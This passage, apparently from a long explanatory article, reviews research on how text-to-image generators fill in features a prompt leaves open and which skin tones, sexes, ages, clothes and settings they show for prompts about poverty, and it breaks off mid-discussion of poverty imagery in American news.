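# Stereotypes in AI-generated images and the problem of depicting "a poor person"

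## Why must an image generator choose features the prompt does not mention?

An image generator, or text-to-image model, produces pictures from a written request called a prompt. People use generators such as Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 to illustrate news stories, textbooks and advertisements. For several years researchers have asked whether the people in these pictures follow stereotypes, which are widely shared beliefs that tie a trait such as poverty to a social group. The problem starts with how little a prompt specifies. The prompt "a poor person" mentions only a person and a lack of money, but the resulting picture shows a particular person, with features the prompt did not mention.

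A picture of "a poor person" must show someone with a skin colour, an apparent sex and age, a build, an expression, a posture, and clothes in some state of repair. It must also show them somewhere, such as a street, field or kitchen, in a country the viewer may recognise from its buildings and plants. The picture also needs a direction of light, a camera height, and a style, such as a photograph or drawing. Researchers use the term underspecification when a prompt, like this one, leaves open features that the picture must show. A default is a feature that a generator tends to show when nobody has asked for one.

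Poverty adds another difficulty because a lack of money has no fixed appearance. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *IMPLICIT-Bench* while building a test set from recorded stereotypes. Seventy-three of their scenes contrasted socioeconomic status. They had a generator, Qwen-Image, draw each scene with one side of the contrast named and then with the other, and used two automated judges to classify which side each picture showed. Both versions were recognisable in 12% of the paired attempts according to one judge and 5% according to the other. Either the generator failed to draw the difference or the judges failed to detect it. For viewers to recognise a person as poor, the picture therefore needs a visible marker of poverty, such as torn clothes or a ruined house, which the prompt does not mention either.

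### What a sentence can leave out

*Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) starts from the idea of a scene, a small piece of a real or imagined world. A text describing a scene and a picture depicting it both leave most of it out, but they leave out different parts. A caption can include the fact that Michelle Obama was born in Chicago in 1964, which no portrait can show. The portrait shows how she is sitting and where the light falls, which the caption can omit.

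Writers leave out some facts because everybody assumes them. Hutchinson and colleagues call these unmarked defaults, and one of their examples is that people in pictures normally wear clothes whether or not the text mentions any. Other details, such as the texture of a carpet, may not matter to the writer. The meaning of some words also depends on place, so a "tall person" may be a different height to a reader in Japan than to one in South Africa. A picture of a man counting money in a car needs banknotes of some currency and a steering wheel on one side or the other, and a picture of a monkey cutting a cake needs something for the monkey to cut with.

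"Poor", like "tall", is relative to a standard. Someone who counts as poor in Norway may own a phone and a warm coat, while someone who counts as poor in rural Malawi may own neither. The prompt does not specify which standard to apply, so the generator must also choose a country, and that choice affects the climate, the style of building and the likely population.

Defaults that captions leave unstated deserve the most attention when the picture shows a person. A writer in English can mention a boss or a beggar without giving the person's sex or skin colour, and people describing pictures tend to mention what they find noteworthy or unexpected. If caption writers do this, the word "person" with no further description will mostly accompany pictures of people those writers consider ordinary. A model can then learn to associate the word with such people even though no caption states the link.

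A written description can leave out a person's skin colour. A novelist can write about a poor woman for three hundred pages without mentioning her complexion, and readers will imagine it differently or not at all. But every part of a face in a photographic image has some colour, so an image generator has to choose one unless it turns the figure away from the viewer or draws a stick figure.

Hutchinson and colleagues expected that a model would fill in details the prompt leaves open by falling back on correlations in its training data, so that "a boss addressing workers" might yield a boss with masculine features. Their position paper includes sample pictures but no counts, so on its own it does not establish that models behave this way. However, the way generators work gives good reason to believe that they do.

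### How a picture comes out of noise

Most of the generators that outside researchers have been able to open up and study are diffusion models. Their developers collect a very large number of captioned pictures, many of them from the web. In training, a program takes one picture, mixes random noise into it, and hands the result to a neural network together with the caption. The network has to predict the noise. In the notation of *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the noisy picture is

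xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean picture, ε is the random noise, and aₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the noise level t rises. The picture is still clearly visible when aₜ is 0.9, but at 0.01 it has only a tenth of its original strength and nearly everything else is noise. A second network, the text encoder, turns the caption into numbers that the first network takes as input. After each attempt, training adjusts the first network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and true noise.

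To make a new picture, the generator reverses this process. It starts from pure noise, then predicts the noise and removes some of it, perhaps twenty to fifty times, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the picture, which a last component expands to full size.

Because the network is trained to minimise squared error, its best prediction from heavy noise and a caption is a blurred average of all the pictures that could be under the noise, each weighted by how likely it is. The caption narrows the range of possible pictures, but features it doesn't mention still vary in the same proportions as in the matching training pictures. If seven in ten of the training pictures that went with "a poor person" showed someone outdoors, a perfectly trained network, started many times from fresh noise, would put the person outdoors about seven times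 in ten. Real systems depart from this ideal, partly because they use guidance, a setting that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but somewhat reduces their variety.

Any single picture must show one option or another for a feature the prompt leaves open, and the random noise it starts from helps determine which. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) describes the usual way to get five different pictures of tulips, which is to draw five samples of noise and run each with the same prompt. All five samples come from the same bell curve, but some lead to pictures that fit the prompt even under weak guidance, while others lead to pictures that drift away from it under strong guidance.

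The random starting noise is not biased toward any kind of person, so if most starts produce the same kind, it is because of how the trained network transforms them. Dai and colleagues tested how stable such tendencies are. From 4,705 candidate scenes, they kept the 1,831 in which Qwen-Image leaned toward a recorded stereotype when the prompt left the relevant attribute open. They then generated images of 300 kept scenes and 300 rejected ones from new random starts. This time, 61.2% of the kept scenes and 8.7% of the rejected ones leaned toward the stereotype. The tendency therefore depends largely on the combination of model and prompt, while chance determines the individual picture.

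The headline figure comes only from scenes chosen for having a default. On those scenes, Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of pictures and its opposite in 5%. Before selection, only about a third of the scenes leaned toward the stereotype at all.

Some newer systems, including Google's Gemini image models, generate pictures inside a multimodal language model, a large network that handles both text and images. The companies publish little about how these models work, so the studies of noise and steps below do not automatically apply to them. But these models must also choose features the prompt does not mention. *Steering Generative Models for Accessibility* (2026) shows four pictures that Nano Banana Pro made from one request, a pictogram of the New York skyline at night, and they differ in background, lettering and perspective. Dai and colleagues tested four systems, including GPT Image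 2 and Nano Banana 2, by asking for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony. The couple was white in the examples from all four, although the prompt did not mention race.

### When the open features settle

A model does not deliberate over unrequested features, though researchers often write that it "decides" on them. At the start of the run, the half-formed picture could still become either a man or a woman, and at some point before the end, one of those outcomes is no longer possible.

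Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, calculate how the choice between kinds of picture becomes settled as noise is removed. They use a simplified model in which all kinds are equally common and each forms a bell-shaped cloud around its own average. For any two kinds, λ is the squared distance between their averages divided by the variance around them at a given noise level. For a noisy picture of the first kind, the logarithm of the odds that it belongs to the first kind rather than the second has mean λ/2 and variance λ. When λ is 0.1, typical odds are about 1.05 to 1, and the picture could still become either kind. When λ is 25, they are roughly 270,000 to 1. Removing noise raises λ, so the choice goes from open to settled through a middle stretch where λ is around 1. As pictures get larger, that stretch becomes relatively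 narrower under one common noise schedule but stays broad under another.

A difference that covers much of the canvas puts the two averages far apart, so λ grows large while the noise is still heavy. For a small difference, λ grows large only after the noise has decreased. Handke and colleagues saw this order in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model, when they compared "a wooden chair" with versions that added one thing to the scene. Blue walls or a change to black and white settled early, while a window or a cat took longer.

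Those additions were all in the prompt. The most direct evidence on features that nobody requested comes from Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*. They studied Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which makes a picture in 28 steps, and trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the generator's internal numbers partway through. The training set held about 2.5 million questions with answers, drawn from 500,000 generated pictures. They trained one such reader for step 6, one for step 13 and one for step 21, and tested them on 1,000 new prompts, with 3,000 questions about things the prompt had stated and 3,000 about things it had not. A typical question of the second sort concerned the prompt "capital letter a": what colour is the letter? (Dark green, in that case.)

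At step 6, about a fifth of the way through, the reader already answered 66.6% of the questions about unrequested details correctly, as judged by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Guessing can explain some of that score, since the reader got 35.9% right with no internal numbers and 37.5% with the numbers from a different picture. A vision model of similar size scored 43.5% when it looked at the blurry picture at step 6. So a good part of the unrequested detail was present inside the generator before an observer could see it on the canvas.

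The rest appeared gradually, at different rates. Yamamoto and colleagues sorted the questions into twelve categories. Accuracy on layout, lighting, viewpoint and the presence of objects changed little between step 6 and step 21, which suggests they were largely in place by the first reading. Clothing and hair, textures, the exact identity of objects, and colours became much more readable later, though most of the improvement for colours came before step 13.

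The study groups skin colour with the colours of hats, walls and skies, and apparent age with clothing and hair, so it gives no separate timing for either. A low score early on may mean that the detail does not exist yet or that the reader cannot find it. The study also covers only one generator and uses AI judges whose marks nobody checked against human ones.

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) switched prompts partway through generation to find out when each feature of a picture becomes fixed. For example, they changed "a realistic photo of a person" to "a realistic photo of an old person". If the finished picture showed an old person, age had not yet been fixed when the prompt changed. They repeated this test for some 800 combinations of concept and context on five generators. Style, weather,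 season, time of day and colour became fixed first, and age and gender around the middle. In two older models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, ethnicity remained changeable for longer than the other demographic features, and accessories were among the last features to become fixed.

The two studies seem to disagree about colour, probably because they mean different things by it. The overall colouring of a scene, as with the blue walls, is a large feature that is set early, while the colour of a scarf is a small detail.

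The disagreement over when gender forms is harder to explain. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found that the difference in layout between a picture of a man and one of a woman reached about 80% of its final size within the first 10 to 20% of steps, and that gender became recognisable at about the same time. When the word for one gender guided the opening steps and was then switched for the other, the second gender appeared in only 50 to 81% of pictures in three of the four models. *LightFair* (2025), by contrast, found gender almost indistinguishable in a picture of a doctor with 70% of the noising schedule still to undo, and it places hair and facial features in the later stages. Part of the gap may come from looking at the canvas, where features show up late. But *Strike a POSE* also used decoded pictures, and it found that gender formed later in one model,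 PixArt-Σ, than in the rest. The timing probably varies with the generator, and prompts that name a gender may behave differently from prompts that do not.

None of these experiments used a prompt about poverty, but in all of them the broad scene formed before most of the fine detail. This order could matter because Sammani and colleagues also found that features that suit their surroundings can be added later in the run than features that clash with them. A baby, for example, could be added later to a playground than to a bus stop, and a female football player or a male cashier also had to be added earlier. If a prompt for a poor person first produces a dusty street, the generator would then more easily add the kinds of people who most often appeared on dusty streets in its training pictures. This is an extrapolation and would need to be tested.

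### Where in the network it happens

The layers of a diffusion network include cross-attention layers, where each part of the forming picture uses information from the prompt, and self-attention layers, where the parts of the picture use information from one another. Most earlier attempts to trace or edit the information stored in a model focused on the cross-attention layers, which makes sense for things the prompt mentions.

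In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied how an image generator chooses features the prompt does not mention. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts such as "a photo of a person", had a separate classifier label each result as, say, a man or a woman, and then tested which layers' internal numbers best predicted the label. The numbers from the self-attention layers were clearly better predictors. The researchers propose that the difference must come from the starting noise, because the word "person" carries no gender for cross-attention to pass on. In their account, one region of the noise happens to favor a certain hairstyle and another favors lipstick, and self-attention combines these hints into one consistent face.

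The researchers tested the idea by adjusting the model's internal values. They measured the distance between the mix of people in the pictures and a chosen reference mix, where zero means a perfect match. For gender, the unadjusted model scored 0.564. Adjusting the values after cross-attention layers lowered the score to 0.365, and adjusting them after self-attention layers lowered it to 0.085. The self-attention adjustment also gave the lower score for age (0.273 against 0.612) and race (0.298 against 0.428).

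Other results in the paper suggest that the location is less exact. When Zaleska and colleagues retrained layers instead of nudging them, self-attention did better for gender but worse for both age and race. In the larger model SDXL, they altered 20 of 70 self-attention layers to push pictures of "the USA president" toward Barack Obama, which worked 83% of the time. Altering 20 layers picked at random still worked 51% of the time. In the models they studied, self-attention seems to have the strongest influence on unrequested features, but it does not seem to be the only place where they can be changed.

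In the same work, a simple classifier using only the generator's internal numbers could often distinguish pictures of women made from the prompt "a photo of a person" from those made from "a photo of a woman". It was right about 71% of the time for women and 62% for men, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that the generator produces a woman somewhat differently when the prompt doesn't request one, so experiments that insert words into the prompt may miss part of how defaults arise.

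### Would a longer prompt settle it?

A user can name the features, which helps, but every description leaves others open. Chakraborty and colleagues asked four generators for a man and for a woman in each of 20 occupations, starting both pictures from the same noise. The prompts specified the person's sex and job, but not their activity or age. Across all four generators, the men were more often working on the task, while the women more often posed or stood idle. The women also looked younger than the men in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and generator, by between 1.8 and 9.1 years on average. A request for "a poor old woman in Lisbon" would likewise leave her posture, her expression and the state of her coat to the model.

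Image generators also do not always draw a feature that the prompt does mention. Dai and colleagues report that Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation". When they asked for a woman mover, it still drew a man in every picture they sampled. In scenes where all three pictures from a prompt that left the attribute open had shown the stereotype, requests that agreed with the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 54% for requests for the opposite. The stereotyped attribute still appeared in 31% of the pictures that should have shown the opposite.

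### Is filling in a hallucination?

In work on language models, "hallucination" means content that comes from the model's prior knowledge or biases instead of from the input. Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, propose using the word for images too. Existing tests mostly check whether an image contains what was requested. Kasaei and Rohban regard this as a lower bound on quality because it detects what is missing but overlooks what the model has added. They sort the additions into objects (oranges in "a bowl of apples"), relations (a man walking the dog in "a man and a dog") and attributes. An attribute hallucination occurs when the prompt names a thing without describing it and the model gives it an attribute that the prompt does not imply. Their examples are doctors who are consistently male and in white coats, and wedding cakes that are always tall, tiered and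 white.

The proposal is useful, since a test that only checks for requested items would give full marks to a generator that made every doctor a man. Taken literally, though, the definition covers too much. A photograph of a doctor must show the doctor clothed or unclothed, and at some apparent age. No generator could avoid attribute hallucination in this sense and still produce photographs of people. Kasaei and Rohban write that models assign such properties "rather than staying neutral", but a photographed face has no neutral colour. Object hallucination is different because the generator could have left the oranges out and shown a bowl of only apples.

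Whether a feature counts as an invention also depends on what the prompt implies. Torn clothes on "a poor person" might count as an invention, since the user did not ask for them, or as part of carrying out the request, since without some marker of poverty the picture would just show a person. The definition does not settle which. Skin colour is a clearer case, because poverty does not imply any particular colour, but the picture must show one.

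The two authors' examples use the words "consistently" and "always", which suggests a more workable test. A single picture of a white, tiered wedding cake or a male doctor is ordinary. The complaint is about what happens over a hundred requests, and nobody can check that by inspecting one image. For "a poor person", the test is to run the same prompt many times and count who appears.

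## Whom do image generators show when asked for a poor person?

In an early study, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues generated 100 pictures with Stable Diffusion from the prompt "A photo of the face of a poor person". The faces had dark skin and features that the researchers describe as stereotypically Black. The description "An attractive person" produced faces closer to what they call a white ideal, with pale skin, blue eyes or long straight hair. The finding about poverty is based on looking at the faces, not on a count of skin tones.

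The researchers then tried to override the default by asking for "a white poor person". Most of the faces still had darker skin, now with features such as blue eyes. This is stronger evidence than the original hundred faces because the prompt specified skin colour and the model still mostly got it wrong.

Bianchi and colleagues also tested the association in reverse, with prompts that named a nationality but didn't mention wealth. The prompt for an American man "with his car" produced a shiny new car, while those for Ethiopian and Iraqi men produced cars that were broken or in bad condition. The prompt "an Ethiopian man" often produced someone who looked malnourished.

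Adding words for wealth to the prompt did not reliably produce pictures of wealth. When the researchers asked for an African man and his "fancy house" or "mansion", Stable Diffusion still drew a simple hut or a broken building. With "a wealthy African man and his house", the man wore a suit but the house did not improve. A Google image search for an African man and his mansion showed that such pictures exist, turning up a man in opulent African dress in front of an ornate house. OpenAI's DALL-E, which already had measures against stereotyping, also drew shabbier houses for an African man than for an American one. When both men stood beside the same house, it was in good condition.

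The paper shows two random examples for each of its nationality prompts, which establishes that these pictures occur easily but not how often. A generator's pictures of poor people and its pictures of particular nationalities also need separate tests, because it could draw poor people in every skin tone and still give every Ethiopian a broken car.

### Measuring skin tone, and why it is not race

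Most later studies measure skin tone, which is different from counting people by race. Race is a social category that depends on ancestry, how people identify themselves and how others classify them, and a generated face has no ancestry or identity of its own. Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, point out that skin tones vary widely within racial groups and that no tone is exclusive to one group. A dark-skinned face could represent someone from Chennai, Addis Ababa or Salvador. A darker average skin tone therefore does not establish that a generator drew more Black people.

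Skin tone still matters in its own right. Colorism is unequal treatment according to skin tone, both between racial groups and within them. *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) cites research in which people with darker skin had worse outcomes in education and marriage than their lighter-skinned siblings.

Maurya and colleagues use the Monk Skin Tone scale, which runs from 1 (light) to 10 (dark), with a sample colour for each step. They preferred it to the older Fitzpatrick scale, whose six types are based on how skin reacts to ultraviolet light and mostly describe lighter skin. Wilson and colleagues use a program that finds the skin in the picture and a formula that converts its colours into a lightness value, L*, from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Higher values mean lighter skin, the reverse of the Monk scale. The conversion is useful because equal steps in L* look roughly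 equal to the eye, which is not true of the red, green and blue values stored in an image file.

Lighting can distort the results of either method. Balestri's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two commercial generators, warns that raw colour values can make a difference in lighting look like a difference in skin tone. If a generator tends to put poor people in dim rooms, their faces will measure darker even when their skin tone is meant to be the same. Wilson and colleagues therefore asked for daylight and a neutral background in every prompt, and Maurya and colleagues asked for identity-card photographs. These requests reduce the problem, but a generator may not follow them equally well for every kind of person.

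### Same job, different family income

The experiment by Maurya and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of income. For each of 210 job titles, they requested one portrait of a worker "from a high income family" and another of a worker "from a low income family", both facing the camera for a government identity card. They also wrote a stricter version of each prompt, which added no makeup, a neutral expression and a plain background. They sent all four prompts for every job to three commercial systems and reported 2,515 usable portraits, although the exclusions they list would leave 2,505. They then used GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI language model that also processes images, to rate the skin tone of each face on the Monk scale.

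Light skin, which the researchers defined as tones 1 to 5, appeared in 96.4% of the high-income portraits and 69.4% of the low-income portraits. All three systems produced light skin more often in high-income portraits, though the size of the difference varied.

| System | Mean Monk tone, high income | Mean Monk tone, low income | Shift toward dark | Light faces, high income | Light faces, low income |
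|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.54 | 100.0% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 1.61 | 97.9% | 59.7% |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 0.79 | 91.4% | 65.0% |

The experiment found a shift in skin tone, but most of the low-income faces were still light, so these systems do not have a uniformly dark-skinned default for people from poor families. The average low-income face was only just light, however, falling just below the line between 5 and 6. Elsewhere, the same paper sorts tones into light (1–3), fair (4–6) and dark (7–10), which would make the average low-income face fair in all three systems.

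The shift is large compared with the typical spread of scores. Cohen's d, which divides the shift by that spread, was 1.82 for GPT-5 Image Mini, 1.57 for Gemini and 0.70 for Grok. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen low-income portrait would be darker than a randomly chosen high-income one about nine times in ten for GPT-5 Image Mini and about seven times in ten for Grok.

However, every prompt named an income. Without portraits of the same workers generated with no income in the prompt, it is unclear whether "low" darkened the faces, "high" lightened them, or both. Family income is also a mild way to express poverty. A lawyer from a low-income family may now be rich, and most users who type "a poor person" don't have in mind someone with a job and an identity card. That prompt might well produce a bigger shift.

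The researchers replaced some job titles with local ones, such as "boda boda driver" (an East African motorcycle-taxi driver) in place of "chauffeur", partly to sharpen the contrast between lighter and darker faces. It is reasonable for a generator to draw a boda boda driver as East African whatever the family income, so including such titles makes the overall averages a poor guide to what an ordinary user would get. The local titles cannot explain the income gap by themselves, because each title appeared with both incomes, but they may have changed the gap's size if the income wording affected some titles more than others. The analysis pools all the titles instead of comparing the richer and poorer versions of each worker.

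Jobs made about as much difference to skin tone as income did. The ten jobs shown with the lightest skin, including pharmacist and data scientist, averaged 3.36 on the Monk scale. The ten shown with the darkest skin, including herdsman and auto-rickshaw driver, averaged 5.25. Each title had only about a dozen portraits, so picking out the extremes exaggerates the difference somewhat. "Plumber junior" was among the jobs shown with the lightest skin in all three systems, so manual work did not always mean darker skin.

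### Can an AI judge be trusted with this?

Before using GPT-5 mini as a judge, Maurya and colleagues tested it on photographs of 19 real people whose Monk tones were known. Its ratings were off by 0.93 points on average. That error is larger than Grok's shift of 0.79, but smaller than the average error of 1.46 among 60 human volunteers. The best volunteer was off by 1.20.

Random errors of this size would not undermine the result, because each average in the table covers roughly 420 portraits and errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out. The researchers' 95% confidence interval for Grok's shift runs from 0.64 to 0.95 points, well above zero.

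A consistent error would be more serious. If the judge rates a face as darker because the person wears a frayed collar or looks like a labourer, that error becomes part of the measured gap, and adding more portraits will not remove it. The researchers tested the judge only on real photographs and acknowledge that it may behave differently on generated ones. A simple check would be to rate patches of skin cropped from the portraits, without the clothes or the rest of the face.

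The stricter prompts offer some evidence that the surroundings don't explain most of the shift toward darker faces. With a plain background and neutral expression, the shift fell from 1.65 to 1.43 points for Gemini, from 1.69 to 1.52 for GPT-5 Image Mini and from 0.95 to 0.64 for Grok. The statistical uncertainty was large enough that the true reduction could be zero in each case. If a poor-looking street were the main cause, removing it should have reduced the shift much more. But the looser prompt also specified an identity-card photo, which would normally have a plain background, so this was a fairly weak test.

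### The result depends on the word for poverty

Wilson and colleagues studied 93 identities that psychologists had catalogued as stigmatised, including being "working class or poor", having psoriasis, being divorced and having a criminal record. They generated 50 pictures of each with three versions of Stable Diffusion (1.5, 2.1 and the larger SDXL).

In version 1.5, faces for that prompt had an average lightness of 61.2, compared with 66.8 for a person with no label. In version 2.1, the averages were 52.9 and 58.1. The gap grew from about 5 points to about 20 in SDXL, where faces averaged 38.1 for "working class or poor" and 58.3 for the unlabelled person. SDXL's pictures of Black or African American people averaged 32.7, which is much closer to its average for poor people than to its average for unlabelled people.

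The result for poverty is more striking than the paper's general conclusion about stigma suggests. Wilson and colleagues emphasise that stigmatised people's skin became darker from one version to the next, but so did the skin of people with no stigma. In SDXL, skin tone averaged 57.5 across all stigmatised identities, almost the same as for the unlabelled person. People with less than a high-school education were lighter, at 63.3. SDXL seems to associate darker skin with poverty in particular, not with everything that lowers a person's standing.

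That inference is based on 50 pictures per version and a phrase that groups poor people with working-class people, most of whom are not poor. The SDXL faces also varied more in colour for this prompt than for a person with no identity label, so they were not all equally dark. The list of 93 identities included being homeless and living in public housing, which would have made useful comparisons, but the published table averages them with 18 unrelated identities.

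*GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) also used SDXL, and generated more than 1,000 pictures for each of 40 short descriptions. The average skin tone differed between the two kinds of poor people it covered. "A homeless person" had an average Monk tone of 8.22, far darker than "a business executive" at 5.55. "A welfare recipient" averaged 6.73, almost identical to "a philanthropist" at 6.72.

The same project turns each set of pictures into one composite portrait. A program discards faces that are turned away, lines up the eyes of the rest, and takes the median value for each pixel. Composites are easy to grasp but can mislead. One classifier labelled the composite welfare recipient a man, although a different classifier had labelled 56% of the individual pictures as women. Ding and colleagues also warn that very different sets of people can produce similar composites, because the method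 removes the variation among faces. Counts of the individual pictures are better evidence of whom the model shows.

Monk scores should be compared only within a single study, because some of the difference between studies probably comes from their methods. Ding and colleagues matched measured colours to the nearest step on the scale, whereas Maurya and colleagues had an AI model assess the whole picture. The lightest groups in GLEaN, such as receptionists, averaged 5.13, the same as the low-income portraits from GPT-5 Image Mini in the experiment on family income.

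### Sex and age

A classifier labeled 96% of the homeless people in SDXL's images as male, but 56% of the welfare recipients and 86% of the orphans as female. The sex of the poor person shown therefore also depends on the word used in the prompt. These are the clearest figures available, but they come from a single 2023 model.

*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) examined sex, age and apparent race in images from two open models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1. It compared high-income jobs such as doctor, chief executive and politician with low-income ones such as janitor, waiter and farmer. Both models drew mostly men in both groups, but the share of men was smaller in the low-income jobs. In Stable Diffusion's images, women made up 6% of the high-income group and 15% of the low-income group. In Flux-1's images, men made up 98% of the high-income group and 79% of the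 low-income group.

Stable Diffusion showed more seniors in low-paid jobs than in high-paid ones (22% against 16%), while Flux-1 showed fewer (33% against 52%). The models also differed on race. In Stable Diffusion's images, the share of white people fell from 70% in high-income jobs to 43% in low-income ones, and the share of Latino people rose from 3% to 32%. Flux-1 showed little racial difference between the two groups because it made most people in both white, so the small difference is not a sign that it represents people well.

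This small study relied on people's visual judgments of race and counted teachers among the low-income workers. It pooled the results for "poor" with those for other negative descriptions, such as "ignorant", so readers can't isolate a figure for poverty. In both models, about nine in ten of the people in the pooled images were men, and the racial mix was not notably different from that for positive descriptions.

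Maurya and colleagues also noticed people who looked underage in some of their working portraits, most often from Grok 2 and for titles containing the word "helper". They did not count these cases, so the rate is unknown, but the observation is worth following up.

### Clothes and surroundings

None of these studies counted torn clothes or ruined houses in pictures of "a poor person", although viewers would probably notice these signs of poverty first. The closest evidence comes from prompts that named a place.

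Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of everyday objects, first without naming a location and then in North America, Asia and Africa. According to a model that compares images, 96% of the kitchens and 99% of the front doors generated without a location most resembled the North American ones. Stable Diffusion therefore defaulted to a fairly comfortable American setting, and naming Africa in the prompt was enough to make the objects look poor.

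Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, covered far more countries. He asked DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro for people from 206 countries cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop, with one picture for each combination. Traditional clothing appeared in 28.4% of the 2,060 pictures. The share was 53.3% for countries the World Bank classes as low-income and 41.6% for lower-middle-income countries. Of the jogging and soccer pictures, 15.9% showed someone in clothes unsuitable for the activity.

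Traditional clothing is not a sign of poverty, and some of it is very expensive. In the study, clothing was also more closely related to region than to national income. The Middle East and North Africa, which includes rich Gulf states, had the highest share of traditional clothing, at 70.4%. Still, people from poorer countries more often appeared in clothes that mark them as foreign to a Western viewer, even while jogging. Gemini, the newer model, used traditional clothing less often overall than DALL-E 3, but in its images the clothing was more closely tied to national income.

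Part of the cause may be prompt rewriting, in which OpenAI's system expanded each request before DALL-E 3 drew it. Alsudais found the word "traditional" in 88% of the rewritten prompts for cooking but in only 1% of those for working on a laptop. It appeared in half of the rewritten prompts that produced pictures with traditional clothing and in a sixth of the others. The word sometimes described the food, so its presence does not prove that the rewriting led to the traditional clothing. Three automated tools for rating how well a picture fits its prompt also gave higher average scores to the pictures with traditional dress, so a developer who relied on them could end up selecting for it.

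Clothes may be harder to change than backgrounds. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) placed 92 kinds of worker in settings unrelated to their jobs. Typical garments, tools and demographic features mostly stayed, while the scene and camera framing changed. The study tested only four models, all open, and its prompts concerned occupations. If poverty works the same way, asking for a poor person in a library would change the background more than the clothes.

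### What is known about the newest systems

Recent audits have covered newer generators but have not reported whom they show for "a poor person". They do give some idea of the generators' general defaults, which a poverty prompt might change. *EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven systems, including GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, on scenes of people in danger. Most of the people in danger were men, as were most of the nearest bystanders. Medium skin tones were the most common, and dark ones made up less than 7% of either role. According to Ding and colleagues' summary, Balestri's audit of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 found a strong default to white people when prompts mentioned no demographic group, though the two systems leaned in different directions on gender.

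In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing test of bias in generated text to study stereotypes about social class and other traits in images. Each prompt describes two people who differ in, for example, income or religion, and mentions an action without saying which of them did it. The researchers checked whether the systems assigned the action to the person a stereotype would suggest. Four commercial systems, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, did so in 25.9% of photographs on average. The figure was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics.

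The increase is less alarming than it looks because much of it comes from a drop in neutral pictures. A comic has to show who did what, which leaves less room for neutrality. For English prompts, Nano Banana 2 followed the stereotype in 17.4% of photographs and 44.9% of comics, but its neutral pictures fell from 72.5% to 18.8%, so pictures that went against the stereotype must have risen from about 10% to 36%. GPT Image 2's comics went against the stereotype slightly more often than they followed it for English prompts, but not for Korean ones. The published averages combine socioeconomic status, which had ten prompts in English and ten in Korean, with six other categories.

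Some of the class differences were in the story rather than in people's appearance. Park and colleagues used a scenario in which either a truck driver or an optometrist fails to help. They found that the driver's failure came across as confusion or incompetence, while the optometrist had the excuse of a busy schedule.

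## Are the stereotypes already present in the training pictures?

An image generator learns what "a poor person" looks like largely from pictures whose captions mention poverty. Most poor people have never appeared in such a picture. Each photograph in that group is there because people chose to photograph a poor person, put the picture on the web, and mention the poverty in a caption. If those choices favor the same image of poverty, the training pictures will be stereotyped before training begins.

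### When a caption mentions poverty

A photo of a poor woman dancing at her cousin's wedding will appear on the web with a caption about the wedding, but if she is photographed sitting on a pavement with a paper cup, the caption will probably describe her as poor or homeless. This is because people who write captions tend to mention what seems noteworthy and leave out the rest, as Hutchinson and colleagues described.

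An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the web holds 1,000 photographs of poor people, 100 of which show torn clothes, and caption writers mention poverty for half of those 100 but only 2% of the other 900. Of the 68 pictures captioned as showing poverty, 50 (74%) would include torn clothes, compared with 10% of all the pictures of poor people. Captioning multiplies the odds of torn clothes by 25, the ratio of 50% to 2%. Every caption is true, but a generator that copied the captioned pictures perfectly would show about three in four poor people in torn clothes. The same arithmetic applies to skin colour if caption writers mention poverty more readily when the person is Black.

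Nobody seems to have measured these rates for poverty. The closest measurement is for location. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for locations in English captions from three large open collections. One was Re-LAION, a cleaned-up version of LAION, which pairs billions of pictures from the web with their captions. Of the Re-LAION captions that mentioned a kitchen, 83% gave no location, compared with 37% for houses and 20% for flags. Caption writers apparently give the country when it is the point of the picture, and there is little reason to think they treat a person's income differently.

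### Poor Americans in the news

The best evidence on who gets photographed as poor comes from American news. Gilens (1996), in *Race and Poverty in America*, examined every story on poverty and related topics in *Time*, *Newsweek* and *U.S. News & World Report* from 1988 to 1992. The 182 stories contained 214 pictures of 635 poor people, and he could determine race for 560 of them. He also drew a random 50 of the 534 poverty stories on the three main television networks' weeknight news. Of the 1,100 poor people there whose race he could determine, 65% were Black. The magazines were similar:

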